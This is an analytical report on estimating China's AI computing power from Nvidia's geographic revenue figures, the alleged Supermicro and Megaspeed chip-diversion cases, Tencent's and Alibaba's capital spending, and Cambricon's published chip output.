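When it switched, Nvidia recalculated its older figures, so one year's sales exist in both versions. Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)*, a chart drawn from company figures, preserves the billing version for the year to January 2025. Nvidia's *Segment Information*, a note in its next annual report, has the headquarters version:

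| Year to January 2025 | By billing location | By headquarters |
|---|---|---|
| United States | $61.3 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Singapore | $23.7 billion | not listed |
| Taiwan | $20.6 billion | $23.6 billion |
| China, including Hong Kong | $17.1 billion | $25.0 billion |
| Other | $7.9 billion | $4.4 billion |

The recalculation raised the China line by $7.9 billion, or 46%. For the year before, it raised the line from $10.3 billion to $12.3 billion, only about a fifth, so Chinese companies seem to have moved more of their invoicing abroad over time. In Nvidia's *Form 10-Q* (2025) for the quarter to April 2025, the line was $5.5 billion, and the recalculated figure is $9.7 billion.

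Epoch AI estimates China's 2024 H20 purchases from the 13% of Nvidia's revenue that was billed to China. Counted by customers' headquarters, China's share was 19%. If the whole $7.9 billion difference were H20s at $12,000 each, Epoch would have missed about 660,000 chips, or 99,000 H100e, more than a fifth of ChinaTalk's count of legal imports. The real shortfall is probably much smaller. Nvidia's China revenue also includes gaming and car chips, and other analysts' separate estimate of about a million H20s shipped in 2024 is close to Epoch's.

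The headquarters method can mislead in the other direction. Nvidia reported $19.7 billion in China revenue for the year to January 2026. If all of it came from H20s at $11,400 each, that would be 1.7 million chips. But the H20 sales Nvidia separately disclosed for China that year came to less than $4.7 billion, or about 410,000 chips.

The quarter to April 2026 is an even clearer example. Nvidia reported $4.55 billion in revenue from China, but no shipments of data-centre Hopper chips there and no revenue from its H200 licences. Gaming and car chips can hardly account for all of the $4.55 billion. The division that sells chips for PCs, consoles, workstations, robots and cars earned $6.4 billion worldwide, so 71% of that would have had to come from China. Some of the China revenue may be from networking equipment, and some may be from chips that a manufacturer based in China or Hong Kong,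 such as Lenovo, builds into servers for customers elsewhere. Nvidia doesn't break the figure down.

### Singapore

People most often misread this table's figure for Singapore. Nvidia's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report for the year to January 2025, attributes 18% of revenue to Singapore by billing location, but less than 2% of revenue came from products shipped there. Nvidia says customers use Singapore to centralise their invoicing.

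In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones, and people began asking where it had got its chips. Some commentators pointed to Nvidia's sales figures, in which Singapore, a city-state of about six million people, appeared to be buying nearly a fifth of everything the company sold. They took this as a sign that the chips were passing through Singapore on their way to China.

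The recalculated figures show that this reading was wrong. When Nvidia switched to classifying revenue by customers' headquarters, about $27 billion moved out of the Singapore and "Other" lines. Of that, $16.2 billion was reassigned to the United States, $7.9 billion to China and $3 billion to Taiwan, so most of the money came from American companies that had their invoices sent abroad. Even if all $7.9 billion had been billed in Singapore, Chinese customers would have made up only a third of the Singapore line, and they could legally buy H20s at the time.

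However, the small shipping share doesn't rule out smuggling through Singapore. Two per cent of Nvidia's revenue that year was $2.6 billion. At $28,200 each, the middle of Epoch's price range for 2024, that would buy about 92,000 Hopper chips, two-thirds of the number that ChinaTalk estimates were smuggled to China by all routes in 2024. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia. Smuggling was happening on some scale, but the commentators had chosen bad evidence for it.

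Chips can also go the opposite way. Nvidia sold some H20s to a customer outside China, and a count by product would wrongly put those in China. The error is small, but it shows that even a China-specific chip is good evidence only of the market the seller meant it for.

### Between Nvidia and the user

Most chips pass through several companies before anyone uses them. Nvidia distinguishes between direct customers, which buy from it, and indirect customers, which buy through a direct customer. Server makers are usually direct customers, while cloud companies may be either.

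Nvidia's accounts record only the first sale, from Nvidia to the server maker. Nvidia publishes the country of the buyer's headquarters and, for the largest buyers, their share of its revenue but not their names. Three direct customers provided 54% of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to April 2026.

In the year to January 2026, Taiwanese customers, many of them server makers, provided $42.3 billion of Nvidia's revenue. Nvidia estimated that 76% of its data-centre revenue from them was for end customers in the United States and Europe. It did not say where the other 24%, worth up to $10.2 billion, went. At Epoch's 2025 prices for Hopper chips, that would buy 340,000 to 460,000 of them, with nearly as much computing power as Epoch thinks smugglers brought into China that year. Much of the 24% must have gone to ordinary buyers in Japan, the Gulf, Taiwan and elsewhere, but the table does not show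 whether it did.

The server maker then sells to a cloud company. Nvidia estimates its figures for indirect customers from purchase orders, product specifications and its own sales data. If the server maker is publicly listed, it also publishes accounts, but it rarely has to name its buyers.

Investors learn almost nothing about the last step, when the cloud company rents the chips out. Nvidia told them in 2026 that one "AI research and deployment company" contributed a meaningful amount of Nvidia's revenue by renting from Nvidia's customers, but it did not name the company or give the amount. It made no similar disclosure about the Chinese companies that rent chips in Southeast Asia and Japan.

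### The Supermicro indictment

Supermicro, a Californian company that builds servers around Nvidia's chips, is the best-documented case of a supply chain that allegedly ended in China. In March 2026 prosecutors charged three people connected with the company, including its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, who was also a director and senior vice-president. Agents arrested two of them and the third was a fugitive, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*. Liaw resigned the next day and has pleaded not guilty. The company is not a defendant.

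Prosecutors allege that a company in Southeast Asia ordered servers from Supermicro as if for its own use. According to eWeek's *Super Micro Execs Charged in $2.5B Scheme to Ship Nvidia AI Servers*, Supermicro often assembled the servers in the United States and sent them through its facilities in Taiwan to the company in Southeast Asia. A logistics firm there allegedly repacked them in unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

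The $2.5 billion often quoted for the case is the value of everything the Southeast Asian company bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors say $510 million of that reached China, but this figure covers only three weeks. Anyone estimating smuggling has to guess how much of the remaining $2 billion also ended up there.

Nvidia's revenue table would not have revealed any of this. Supermicro is headquartered in California, so Nvidia's current method counts sales to it as American. If Nvidia also billed Supermicro and delivered to it there, all three methods would attribute the sales to the United States, even though the chips ended up elsewhere.

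Supermicro's accounts would not have helped much either. Fortune (2026), citing the indictment, reported that the middleman was the company's 11th-largest customer in its 2024 financial year, with $99.7 million of purchases. That was less than 1% of Supermicro's sales of about $15 billion, far below the 10% at which a company has to disclose a customer.

Inspections were supposed to catch diverted chips that the accounts could not reveal. Fortune (2026) reported in May that, according to prosecutors, the defendants filled a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers and used hair dryers to peel shipping labels off packages so that they could put them on the fakes. If that is true, a table of revenue by shipping location would have been no better than the other tables at showing where the chips ended up, because someone had made the Southeast Asian address look like the real destination.

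### Megaspeed

The Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed became one of Nvidia's largest buyers in Asia. It is suspected of ordering far more chips than its data centres held, with the missing ones going to China. Nvidia says it has now found nearly all the chips that its 2025 audit missed, but it has not published the count, so outsiders can't compare the number ordered with the number found.

The reported sums are large and don't agree. Rogelberg (2026), in *Nvidia abruptly changed how it reported revenue in Singapore last year*, cites a report in The Information that Megaspeed and its Malaysian subsidiary moved at least $7.5 billion of Nvidia chips to China. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Delays 10-Q Filing After Disclosing Material Control Weaknesses* (2026) reports that Nvidia's internal records listed $13.3 billion in Megaspeed-linked hardware and related transactions across 2024 and 2025. According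 to the article, the records did not show whether every transaction was completed or whether any exports broke the rules. Other reports of the same Nvidia notice don't mention the $13.3 billion, so it is best to treat that figure as unconfirmed.

Nvidia's own table offers a rough test of both figures. Under the headquarters method, a Singaporean company's direct purchases would be counted under "Other". That line came to $8.7 billion for the two years to January 2026, and it also covered direct customers in Europe, Japan, South Korea, India and the Gulf. Purchases of $13.3 billion would exceed the whole line, and $7.5 billion would leave only $1.2 billion for all the other customers. If either figure is roughly right, Megaspeed must have bought most of its chips through server makers, and Nvidia must have recorded that revenue under Taiwan and the United States.

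Several governments have looked into Megaspeed. Singapore's authorities said in November 2026 that they had investigated it and a former executive since February 2025 and had not found enough evidence of espionage, which does not settle whether chips went to China. US authorities are investigating possible breaches of export controls. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang told the Senate in December that he did not believe the company had diverted chips to China, but he accepted that computers with Nvidia chips were reaching the country.

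Alibaba shareholders are suing in New York, alleging that the company understated the risks of its connection with Megaspeed. The case is still at the complaint stage. If it goes further, it could bring out documents on rented chips that have not appeared in any filing.

### The SEC inquiry and the missing Singapore line

Singapore accounted for $10.2 billion of Nvidia's revenue in the quarter to July 2025, which was 22% of the total and 81% more than a year earlier. The next quarterly report had no line for Singapore because Nvidia had switched to reporting revenue by the location of customers' headquarters. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by Rogelberg, Nvidia put Megaspeed on an internal list of blocked customers in June 2025, a few months before the switch.

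That sequence is weak evidence of a motive, though it looks bad. Shiva Rajgopal, an accounting professor at Columbia Business School, told Rogelberg that public information can't show whether concern about Megaspeed caused the change. Nvidia says it made the change because headquarters give a better picture of where its revenue comes from. That explanation has some merit. US export controls have also followed the customer's headquarters since October 2023, and the new method stopped attributing $16 billion of American companies' purchases to places used only for invoicing.

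Huang gave the Senate a different reason on 3 December 2026. He described the new presentation as a way to show investors where the chips ultimately went, according to EconoTimes' *Former SEC Lawyer Challenges Huang Over Nvidia's Singapore Filing* (2026). The presentation can't show that, and Nvidia warns in its own reports that the end customer and shipping location may differ from the customer's headquarters. John Reed Stark, a former SEC lawyer, made the same criticism but accepted that the rules allow the method. Senators Ron Wyden and Elizabeth Warren have asked Nvidia to explain the change in writing by 14 December.

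The SEC is examining Nvidia's accounting, according to several news organisations that cite unnamed sources. Dina (2026) summarises their reports in *SEC examines Nvidia accounting as shares log longest slide since 2008*. The Wall Street Journal reported on 17 November that the inquiry covers whether Nvidia's disclosures misled investors. Reuters reported three days later that enforcement staff were looking at potential accounting issues. A New York Times source said the inquiry was at an early stage and might not lead to charges.

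The SEC has declined to comment. The closest thing to confirmation is Huang's remark to the Senate that he knew of discussions with the agency but not the details. Several reports mention the Singapore change alongside the inquiry, but The New Indian Express' *Nvidia faces US accounting probe amid deepening turmoil* (2026) makes clear that nobody has established a connection.

The numbers in this coverage also need checking. One circulating figure has Nvidia's Singapore revenue rising to $104 billion before the company stopped reporting it separately, but Nvidia's worldwide revenue that quarter was about $46 billion.

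On 4 December Nvidia told the SEC that it could not file its report for the quarter to October on time because it had found "material weaknesses" in its internal controls over financial reporting, meaning faults serious enough that a significant error in the accounts might go unnoticed. It said senior managers had not disclosed relationships as company policy required, and staff had not passed earlier internal reports to the right people. *Nvidia material weaknesses delay its 10-Q as board probe reaches Puri* (Dina, 2026) reports that the board's investigation now covers a former sales chief's connection with a former Supermicro sales leader, and possible breaches of export controls.

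Nvidia also said that investors should no longer rely on the opinion of its auditor, PwC, on those controls. That opinion is separate from the one on the accounts themselves, which Nvidia has not withdrawn. Nvidia says it knows of no misstatement in its past accounts, and it has announced no corrections.

Bomey (2026) reports in *Nvidia acknowledges "material weaknesses in its internal control over financial reporting"* that Nvidia is re-examining "certain shipments of controlled products in Taiwan" for compliance with US rules and for any effect on its accounts. This less noticed part of Nvidia's disclosure may be the most interesting for anyone counting chips. Nvidia has not said which shipments, how many chips or where they went. Taiwan was on the alleged Supermicro route, but nothing published so far connects that route to the shipments under review.

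### What the cases change in the estimates

None of this has yet cast doubt on Nvidia's total revenue, which is the starting point for Epoch's count of all the chips Nvidia has sold. The SEC's 2022 case over sales to cryptocurrency miners did not change Nvidia's revenue total either. If the present inquiry ends the same way, Epoch's worldwide chip count will stand.

Estimates of China's share are much more sensitive, because errors that are small relative to the world total are large relative to China's holdings. Epoch estimates that the servers in the Supermicro case amount to 0.7% of the computing power that the leading chip companies have sold, but 31% of what China has bought legally from foreign suppliers. Similarly, reassigning 1% of Nvidia's compute revenue for the year to January 2026 from other countries to China would shift $1.6 billion, enough to buy 54,000 to 74,000 Hopper chips.

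These cases do not justify every estimate, however. The investment firm Culper Research claims that China still drove more than 20% of Nvidia's compute revenue in that same year, and Senator Warren cites the claim in a June 2026 letter that the Senate Banking Committee (2026) published. That would be over $32 billion, or at least a million Hopper chips. Epoch estimates that the chips smuggled in 2025 had less than half that much computing power. Culper's figure is plausible only if "drove" includes chips that stay in Southeast Asia and serve Chinese customers. Culper has a reason to define the word broadly, because it profits when Nvidia's shares fall.

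Estimates based on sales of a product are more reliable than estimates based on sales to a country. Nvidia's reported H20 sales stayed at $4.6 billion after the change of method, while its reported China revenue for the same quarter rose by three-quarters. The change therefore doesn't affect Epoch's H20 count for early 2025, but Epoch's count for 2024 depends on China's share of revenue and should have a wider range.

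Buyers' disclosures may be more useful than sellers'. Warren's letter also cites an April 2026 Bloomberg report about a Chinese AI company that disclosed $92 million of servers containing banned Nvidia chips. At the prices in the Supermicro case, that is only about 5,000 H100e, but it shows that the chips went to a Chinese company, which Nvidia's revenue table cannot show.

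## Does reported capital spending measure computing power?

Nvidia's accounts cover only sales to a chip's first buyer, while those of Chinese cloud companies cover spending by the eventual owners. Tencent's capital expenditure in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), 527% more than a year earlier. Alibaba's was 50.5 billion yuan. The two companies spent 131.9 billion yuan in total, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *一个季度烧掉1319亿！腾讯、阿里All in AI，资本开支双双激增* (2026), or about as much as they and Baidu were on course to spend in all of 2024.

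It would be wrong to conclude that Tencent bought six times as much computing power as a year before. Getting from capex to working chips takes several steps:

H100e at work = capex × share spent on AI × share of that spent on chips ÷ price per H100e × share of the chips installed and in use

Tencent and Alibaba publish only the first term, and even that has more than one value.

### What Tencent's figures count

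The 81.4 billion yuan comes from 腾讯控股's *截至二零二六年九月三十日止三个月及九个月业绩公布* (2026), Tencent's results announcement to the Hong Kong exchange, which its auditor reviewed but did not audit. The announcement's capital spending figure mainly covers computers, parts and software, data centres, land, office campuses, and intellectual property other than media content. The figure is accrued, so Tencent counts an asset when it receives or recognises it, whether or not it has paid.

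Tencent also reports its capex payments, which came to 65.1 billion yuan in the quarter. Operating capex, which excludes items such as offices, made up 63.6 billion of that and grew by 257%, according to 中财网's *阿里、腾讯释放同一个信号* (2026), an account of Alibaba's and Tencent's earnings calls.

The growth rates differ so much mainly because of what happened a year earlier. In the third quarter of 2025, Tencent's accrued capex was 13 billion yuan, but it paid out 20 billion. Tencent attributed the gap to the 60 days it typically has to pay server suppliers, according to iTiger's *TENCENT Expects 2025 Capex Below Guidance, Sufficient GPU Reserves*. It was still paying for servers that had arrived before the quarter began. Deliveries were also weak, and operating capex had fallen 18% because of changes in the supply chain, according to Dolphin Research's *Tencent (Minutes): Emphasizes AI, but Lowers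 Full-Year Capex Guidance* (2025). The 527% is therefore growth from an unusually low quarter. A better guide to the trend is the 179% rise in accrued capex over the first nine months of the year, from 59.6 billion to 166.2 billion yuan.

Tencent also pays in advance for computing power. It records these prepayments under operating cash flow, outside its capex payments, and doesn't publish the amount. It does report its free cash flow, the cash left after running the business and investing in it, both with and without them. The figure was minus 69.1 billion yuan with the prepayments and plus 16.9 billion without, as 钛媒体's *腾讯控股：第三季度录得负自由现金流691亿元，资本开支付款651亿元* (2026) reports. From the difference, the business news site 凤凰网财经's *腾讯日赚近7亿元，股价跌回去年初* (2026) calculates prepayments of about 86 billion yuan in one quarter, more than either capex figure.

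The same subtraction gives prepayments of 51.4 billion yuan for the second quarter, according to 虎嗅网's *腾讯Q2自由现金流转负138亿元，AI算力预付款成主因* (2026). Over the two quarters Tencent prepaid about 137 billion yuan, slightly more than its accrued capex of 134 billion. The money did leave the company, which went from having 58.2 billion yuan more cash than debt at the end of June to 13.7 billion more debt than cash at the end of September.

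It is easy to count these sums twice, or not at all. Suppose Tencent prepays 10 billion yuan in June for servers that arrive in September:

| | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Prepayments | 10 billion | 0 |
| Capex payments | 0 | 0 |
| Accrued capex | 0 | 10 billion |

Accrued capex alone gives the right total, as does the sum of capex payments and prepayments. Adding prepayments to accrued capex gives 20 billion, and counting only capex payments gives zero.

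Tencent's managers told analysts to use the cash figure of 65 billion yuan instead of the accrued 81 billion to avoid double counting, as 韦 (2026) reported in *腾讯：现金资本支出已经处于峰值水平，预计会开始回落*. That is good advice for analysts who also count the prepayments. For those who don't, the accrued figure is the better guide to what arrived, because the cash figure leaves out servers Tencent paid for in advance. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Capex to Remain at Peak Levels Through 2027* (2026) describes cash capex as prepayments, though Tencent's accounts list the two separately.

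It is unclear how much of Tencent's prepaid equipment has arrived. Accrued capex exceeded capex payments by 16.3 billion yuan in the third quarter, and Dolphin Research suggests in 东方财富网's *腾讯：利润罕见 “倒车”，AI 这笔学费要交到几时？* that the difference may be equipment Tencent had already paid for. But ordinary supplier credit would produce the same gap. On 60-day terms, Tencent's third-quarter payments would cover about a third of that quarter's deliveries and two-thirds of the previous quarter's, or 62 billion yuan, close to the 65.1 billion it actually paid. The same calculation for the second quarter gives 39 billion against an actual 59.3 billion, so payment terms alone can't explain Tencent's payments. If credit explains most of the third-quarter gap, nearly all the prepaid computing power has yet to arrive.

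Some of Tencent's prepayments may never become reported capital spending. Tencent has not disclosed its suppliers, what equipment or services it paid for, the prices or the delivery dates. International accounting rules class money spent on buying equipment as an investing cash flow, but Tencent put the prepayments under operating cash flow, which suggests that some of them pay for services, such as rented chips. Managers also said that some prepaid contracts had been cancelled as circumstances changed, and that prepayments might flow back in some quarters. Dolphin Research asked how much of the money was for the overseas chips that the US restricted in November, but Tencent has given no figure.

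### How much of capex goes on chips

American companies don't report their spending on AI chips separately either, but Epoch AI estimated it for Microsoft and Meta. It started with analysts' estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2024 and Meta for about 11%. It converted those shares to dollars and divided each amount by the company's reported capex. The ratio rose quickly through 2023 and reached about 30% for both companies in 2024.

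Epoch used Meta's capital spending to revise its estimate of Meta's share of Nvidia's revenue. If that share had stayed at 11% in 2025, Nvidia's share of Meta's capital spending would have fallen. Epoch thought that unlikely, because AI was presumably driving the increase in Meta's spending, and raised its estimate to about 13%.

Epoch then reversed the calculation, estimating purchases from capex. This gave Meta 11% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Microsoft 18%, both about 15% below the shares Epoch settled on, 13% and 21%. An estimate for China with an error that small would be very useful. But Epoch calls its model only a sketch, and the two ways of using Meta's capex disagree, with one supporting a share of 13% and the other 11%.

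Meta never confirmed how many of Nvidia's Hopper chips it bought in 2024. In January of that year it said it planned to buy 340,000, which would have been about an eighth of all those Nvidia sold. The research firm Omdia later put Meta's purchases at 224,000, though its count may have covered only part of the year.

The method works for Microsoft and Meta because both rely mainly on Nvidia. It does much worse for companies that buy differently:

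- Google spent about $90 billion on capex in 2025 against Meta's $72 billion, yet analysts think it buys less from Nvidia, because it has its own chips, the TPUs. It spent $12 billion to $13 billion on the TPU chips alone, and several times that on the data centres around them.
- Amazon has the highest capex of all, but a large minority goes on warehouses and other things for its shops.
- Oracle leases its buildings, so it told investors that the "vast majority" of its capex went on equipment. Its capex was about half of Meta's, which would imply 6% of Nvidia's revenue, and Epoch raised that to between 7% and 8%.

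No large Chinese company buys the way Meta does. Alibaba is more like Google, since it designs its own chips. Tencent buys from several suppliers, and Dolphin Research expects it to use more chips next year from Kunlunxin and from Enflame, a chip designer Tencent backs. No one publishes an equivalent of analysts' figures for each customer's share of Nvidia's sales, so there is no reliable data to check a Chinese company's capex against.

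### Converting Tencent's capex into chips

The share of Tencent's capex that goes on chips can still be estimated as a range. Epoch's 30% for Microsoft and Meta is a reasonable low end. For the high end, Goldman Sachs' *China’s AI Providers Expected to Invest $70 Billion in Data Centers* (2025) says that Chinese companies have traditionally spent 50% to 75% of their capex on foreign chips, though this spending is now shifting towards Chinese chips. The calculation below uses 60%. Both ends of the range are assumptions that Tencent has not confirmed.

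These shares combine two steps of the formula, the fraction of capex spent on AI and the fraction of AI spending that goes to chips. If Tencent's non-AI spending is still 13 billion yuan a quarter, equal to its total capex a year ago, AI accounts for the other 84% of capex. Chips would then make up between 36% and 71% of AI spending, and the rest would go to networking, ordinary servers, buildings, and power and cooling equipment.

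The price is just as uncertain. The sales of the Chinese designer Cambricon imply about 226,000 yuan per H100e, while an H100 at $25,000 costs about 167,000 yuan. That gives:

| Share of the 81.4 billion yuan spent on chips (assumed) | Amount | H100e at 226,000 yuan | H100e at 167,000 yuan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 24.4 billion yuan | 108,000 | 146,000 |
| 45% | 36.6 billion yuan | 162,000 | 219,000 |
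| 60% | 48.8 billion yuan | 216,000 | 292,000 |

Tencent's capex in one quarter would therefore have bought between about 110,000 and 290,000 H100e, or 4% to 10% of ChinaTalk's estimate for the whole country. Using the 63.6 billion yuan of operating capex payments instead would lower every figure in the table by 22%. That is less than the difference between the top and bottom rows, so for a single quarter the choice between accrued and cash capex matters less than the share spent on chips, provided both exclude the prepayments.

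The range also depends on which chips Tencent bought, because the price per H100e varies by chip. At $11,400 each, the H20s that Chinese companies bought in early 2025 cost about $76,000 per H100e, three times the price of an H100. By contrast, Epoch says a server rack of Nvidia's GB200s, a Blackwell product, typically costs less than $50,000 per chip, including networking. At 2.5 H100e per chip, that is under $20,000, or 133,000 yuan, per H100e. Tencent can't legally bring Blackwells into China, but it could have put them in a data centre abroad before the November rule. The same 30% to 60% of capex would have bought anywhere from 48,000 H100e in H20s to more than 360,000 in Blackwells.

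Capex figures don't show when chips come into use. CoreWeave indicated in early 2025 that about three months passed between buying chips and earning revenue from them. Tencent's depreciation gives a rough idea of its delay, because a company starts depreciating equipment once it is ready for use. Depreciation of property and equipment rose from 9.6 billion yuan in the second quarter to 12 billion in the third. The extra 2.4 billion corresponds to about 49 billion yuan of new equipment if it lasts five years, or about 29 billion if it lasts three. The true figure would be higher if Tencent finished depreciating some old servers in that time, since that would have lowered the total. Compared with second-quarter capex of 52.8 billion yuan, this suggests that a good part of what Tencent buys is ready within a few months and that it isn't stockpiling on a large scale. The accounts don't show how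 heavily the chips are used after that.

### Alibaba's falling capex

Alibaba's capex fell about 25%, from 67.8 billion yuan in the quarter to June to 50.5 billion in the quarter to September, but was still 60% higher than a year earlier. Alibaba said it had grown over the year because the company was adding computing power, chip components had become more expensive, and it was buying more ordinary processors (CPUs) to run AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps (饶, 2026, *云业务利润倍增、千问百亿投入，阿里Q3资本开支504.77亿*).

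Only the first of these clearly adds H100e. Higher component prices mean that the same money buys less, and CPUs aren't counted in H100e, although agents need them. Alibaba did not say how much each contributed. Under the assumptions used for Tencent, the September quarter's 50.5 billion yuan would buy 67,000 to 181,000 H100e, and the June quarter's 67.8 billion would buy 90,000 to 244,000. The fall in capex may not mean that Alibaba bought fewer chips. If chips made up 45% of its capex in the June quarter and 60% in the September quarter, it spent about 30 billion yuan on them in each.

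Alibaba's use of its own T-Head chips also makes it harder to convert capex into computing power. Cambricon's price includes its profit, whereas Alibaba's capex should record roughly what its own chips cost to make. Alibaba's managers told analysts that using these chips gives the cloud business better margins than buying from outsiders. A yuan of Alibaba's capex may therefore buy more computing power than a yuan of Tencent's, and an estimate based on Cambricon's price would be too low for Alibaba by an unknown amount.

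The two companies' figures may also measure different things. Alibaba normally takes its capex from the cash-flow statement, so the combined 131.9 billion yuan seems to add Alibaba's payments to the value of deliveries to Tencent. Using payments for both companies would give 115.6 billion yuan.

### Computing power that never appears as capex

Companies can also rent chips, and the rent usually doesn't count as capital spending. According to Dolphin Research, Tencent generally records rented computing power as a research and development expense. Tencent's R&D spending, excluding pay, was 15.4 billion yuan in the third quarter, nearly 5 billion more than in the second. Dolphin Research attributes the increase mostly to chip rental and depreciation. The investment bank UBS used a broader measure and estimated the quarter's AI-related operating costs at about 16 billion yuan.

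A small amount of rent can pay for a lot of computing power. At $2 an hour, the rate Epoch assumed for CoreWeave's Hoppers, renting an H100 for a quarter costs about $4,400, less than a fifth of its purchase price. If the whole increase of 5 billion yuan were rent at that rate, it would cover about 170,000 H100s. The true number must be lower, since some of the money is depreciation. But the increase could still represent as many additional chips as the middle of the range estimated from capex, for about a sixteenth of the money.

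Tencent does not seem to record the chips it rents as leased assets on its balance sheet. Depreciation of leased assets, which would include chips that Tencent had exclusive use of for years, rose only from 1.5 billion to 1.7 billion yuan over the year. Tencent probably treats most of its rental deals as services. It also rents chips out, and in its announcement it attributes part of its cloud revenue growth to the extra computing power it gave that business. Adding the chips that Chinese start-ups rent to the chips that Tencent buys would therefore count any chips rented from Tencent twice.

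Reported capex also doesn't show where the computing power is. It covers a company's data centres anywhere in the world, and neither Tencent nor Alibaba discloses how much it spends abroad. Goldman Sachs reported that Chinese cloud companies planned to build across Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. An estimate based on capex is therefore comparable with Epoch's count by owner, but not with the Chinese government's totals.

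The largest gap may be ByteDance, which does not publish accounts. It was reportedly considering spending $70 billion in 2026, nearly as much as the combined capex of Tencent and Alibaba, which was about $79 billion at an annual rate in the third quarter. If ByteDance spends that much, a total for China based on listed companies could miss close to half of what the three spend. Even if ByteDance published accounts, its capex would not include the chips it rents abroad.

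### How banks use capex

Investment banks forecast capex because it affects companies' profits and their suppliers' sales, and people who follow AI use the forecasts to measure China's build-out. In November 2025, Goldman Sachs expected China's cloud companies to raise their capex by about 65% that year. It expected the country's top internet firms to invest more than $70 billion in 2026, only 15% to 20% of what the largest American cloud companies would spend. It also forecast that the electricity capacity of Chinese data centres would grow by 30% in 2025, to 30 gigawatts, but that figure covers every kind of data centre. Goldman Sachs did not convert these forecasts into numbers of chips.

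The $70 billion figure already looks low. Tencent's capital spending for nine months and Alibaba's for six add up to 284 billion yuan, or about $43 billion. That total excludes ByteDance, Baidu, Alibaba's first quarter and the last quarter for both Tencent and Alibaba.

Forecasts for single quarters have missed by more. Analysts expected Tencent to report capex of 32.1 billion yuan for the second quarter of 2026, according to 凤凰网财经's *腾讯Q2营收超预期，算力采购大幅推高资本开支，自由现金流转负* (2026), and it reported 52.8 billion. For the third quarter they expected 55.4 billion, and Tencent reported 81.4 billion. JPMorgan had raised its full-year forecast to 200 billion yuan before the second-quarter results, and Tencent had spent 166 billion by the end of September. Reported capex exceeded the analysts' quarterly forecasts by 64% and then 47%, even though they had access to Tencent's management and earlier accounts.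 An outsider who uses their forecasts to predict China's computing power should allow for errors at least that large.

Capital spending figures, like suppliers' filings, make it easier to compare countries than to count chips. Nvidia's sales to the largest cloud companies were $60.1 billion in its quarter to October 2026. Over nearly the same three months, Tencent and Alibaba's total capital spending was $19.8 billion. If 30% to 60% of that went on chips, they spent $5.9 billion to $11.9 billion on them, or 10% to 20% of Nvidia's sales to the large cloud companies. Including ByteDance might double the Chinese figure, and the American one would also be higher if it counted Google's and Amazon's own chips.

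The same amount of money buys less computing power in China than in the United States. At Cambricon's implied price, a Chinese buyer pays about $34,000 per H100e, while an American company buying racks of GB200s pays less than $20,000, including networking. At those prices, a Chinese company gets at most 59% as much computing power per dollar. If Chinese spending is 15% to 20% of American spending, which is Goldman Sachs' figure, it would buy only 9% to 12% as much computing power. Cheaper construction in China may offset some of this difference by leaving more of the budget for chips, and Alibaba may pay less for T-Head's chips than Tencent pays for Cambricon's.

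Capital spending also depends on equipment prices. Tencent's Martin Lau told analysts that equipment had been expensive in 2026 and would stay so in 2027, but should become much cheaper in 2028. If Lau is right, part of the growth in Tencent's capital spending this year reflects higher prices, and the company could add more new chips in 2028 than in its peak spending year, even if it spends less.

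## How many chips do Chinese makers produce?

ChinaTalk's total for Chinese makers is 904,000 H100e, which combines published sales figures with estimates. Cambricon publishes the number of chips it sells each year, and its accounts are the source of the price of 226,000 yuan per H100e used to convert Tencent's capital spending into a chip count. Huawei makes far more chips but doesn't publish a number, and estimates of its 2025 output range from 200,000 to about 805,000 chips.

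### Cambricon's published count

Cambricon made 127,673 chips and boards in 2025 and sold 117,436, according to its annual report, *2025年年度报告* (2026). It had 857,057 in stock at the end of the year.

Nearly all of the 857,057 chips in Cambricon's stock must be edge chips, the small, cheap chips that go into cameras and other devices. If they were all Siyuan 590s, the company's main chip, they would amount to about 223,000 H100e at 0.26 H100e each, nearly eight times what the company sold that year. A 590 cost about 26,000 yuan to make in 2025, so that many would have a book value of more than 22 billion yuan, but Cambricon valued its whole inventory, raw materials included, at 4.9 billion.

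The sales figure mixes the two kinds as well. Epoch AI separates them using the growth rates in the same table and the revenue of each product line:

- Output rose 409.84% in 2025, so Cambricon made about 25,000 chips in 2024. Epoch assumes that these were all Siyuan 590s.
- Sales rose 201.57%, so Cambricon sold about 38,900 chips in 2024, of which the other 13,900 were edge chips.
- Edge chips earned 6.54 million yuan in 2024, or about 471 yuan each.
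- Edge chips earned 3.39 million yuan in 2025. At 471 yuan each, that is about 7,204 chips.
- 117,436 − 7,204 = 110,232 Siyuan 590s sold in 2025.
- 6.48 billion yuan of data-centre revenue ÷ 110,232 = about 58,760 yuan ($8,500) per chip.
- 110,232 × 0.26 = about 29,000 H100e.

Nobody outside Cambricon knows what its edge chips sold for in 2025, but the price has little effect on the sales estimate. If the price had halved, Cambricon would have sold about 14,400 edge chips and 103,000 Siyuan 590s, 7% fewer than Epoch's figure.

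The conversion to H100e is less certain than the count. Epoch takes the 590's speed, 512 trillion 8-bit operations per second, from a press article. The brokerage Bernstein's rating implies 0.28 H100e per chip, and a 16-bit speed on a slide from a talk by Cambricon's co-founder implies 0.35. Using the slide's speed, the same 110,232 chips equal about 38,000 H100e, a third more than with Epoch's.

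Cambricon's accounts also allow a test of the usual method, which divides revenue by price. Epoch's figures for 2024 imply an average price of 46,560 yuan per chip. An analyst who applied that price to the 2025 revenue would have estimated 139,000 chips, 26% too many, because the average price rose by about a quarter. Epoch suggests that the 2024 price included a steep discount for one early buyer, and that the US ban on the H20 then let Cambricon charge more.

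ChinaTalk estimates that Cambricon made 170,000 AI chips in total. The company sold only about 156,000 chips of all kinds in 2024 and 2025 combined, so the estimate seems too high unless it includes many older models.

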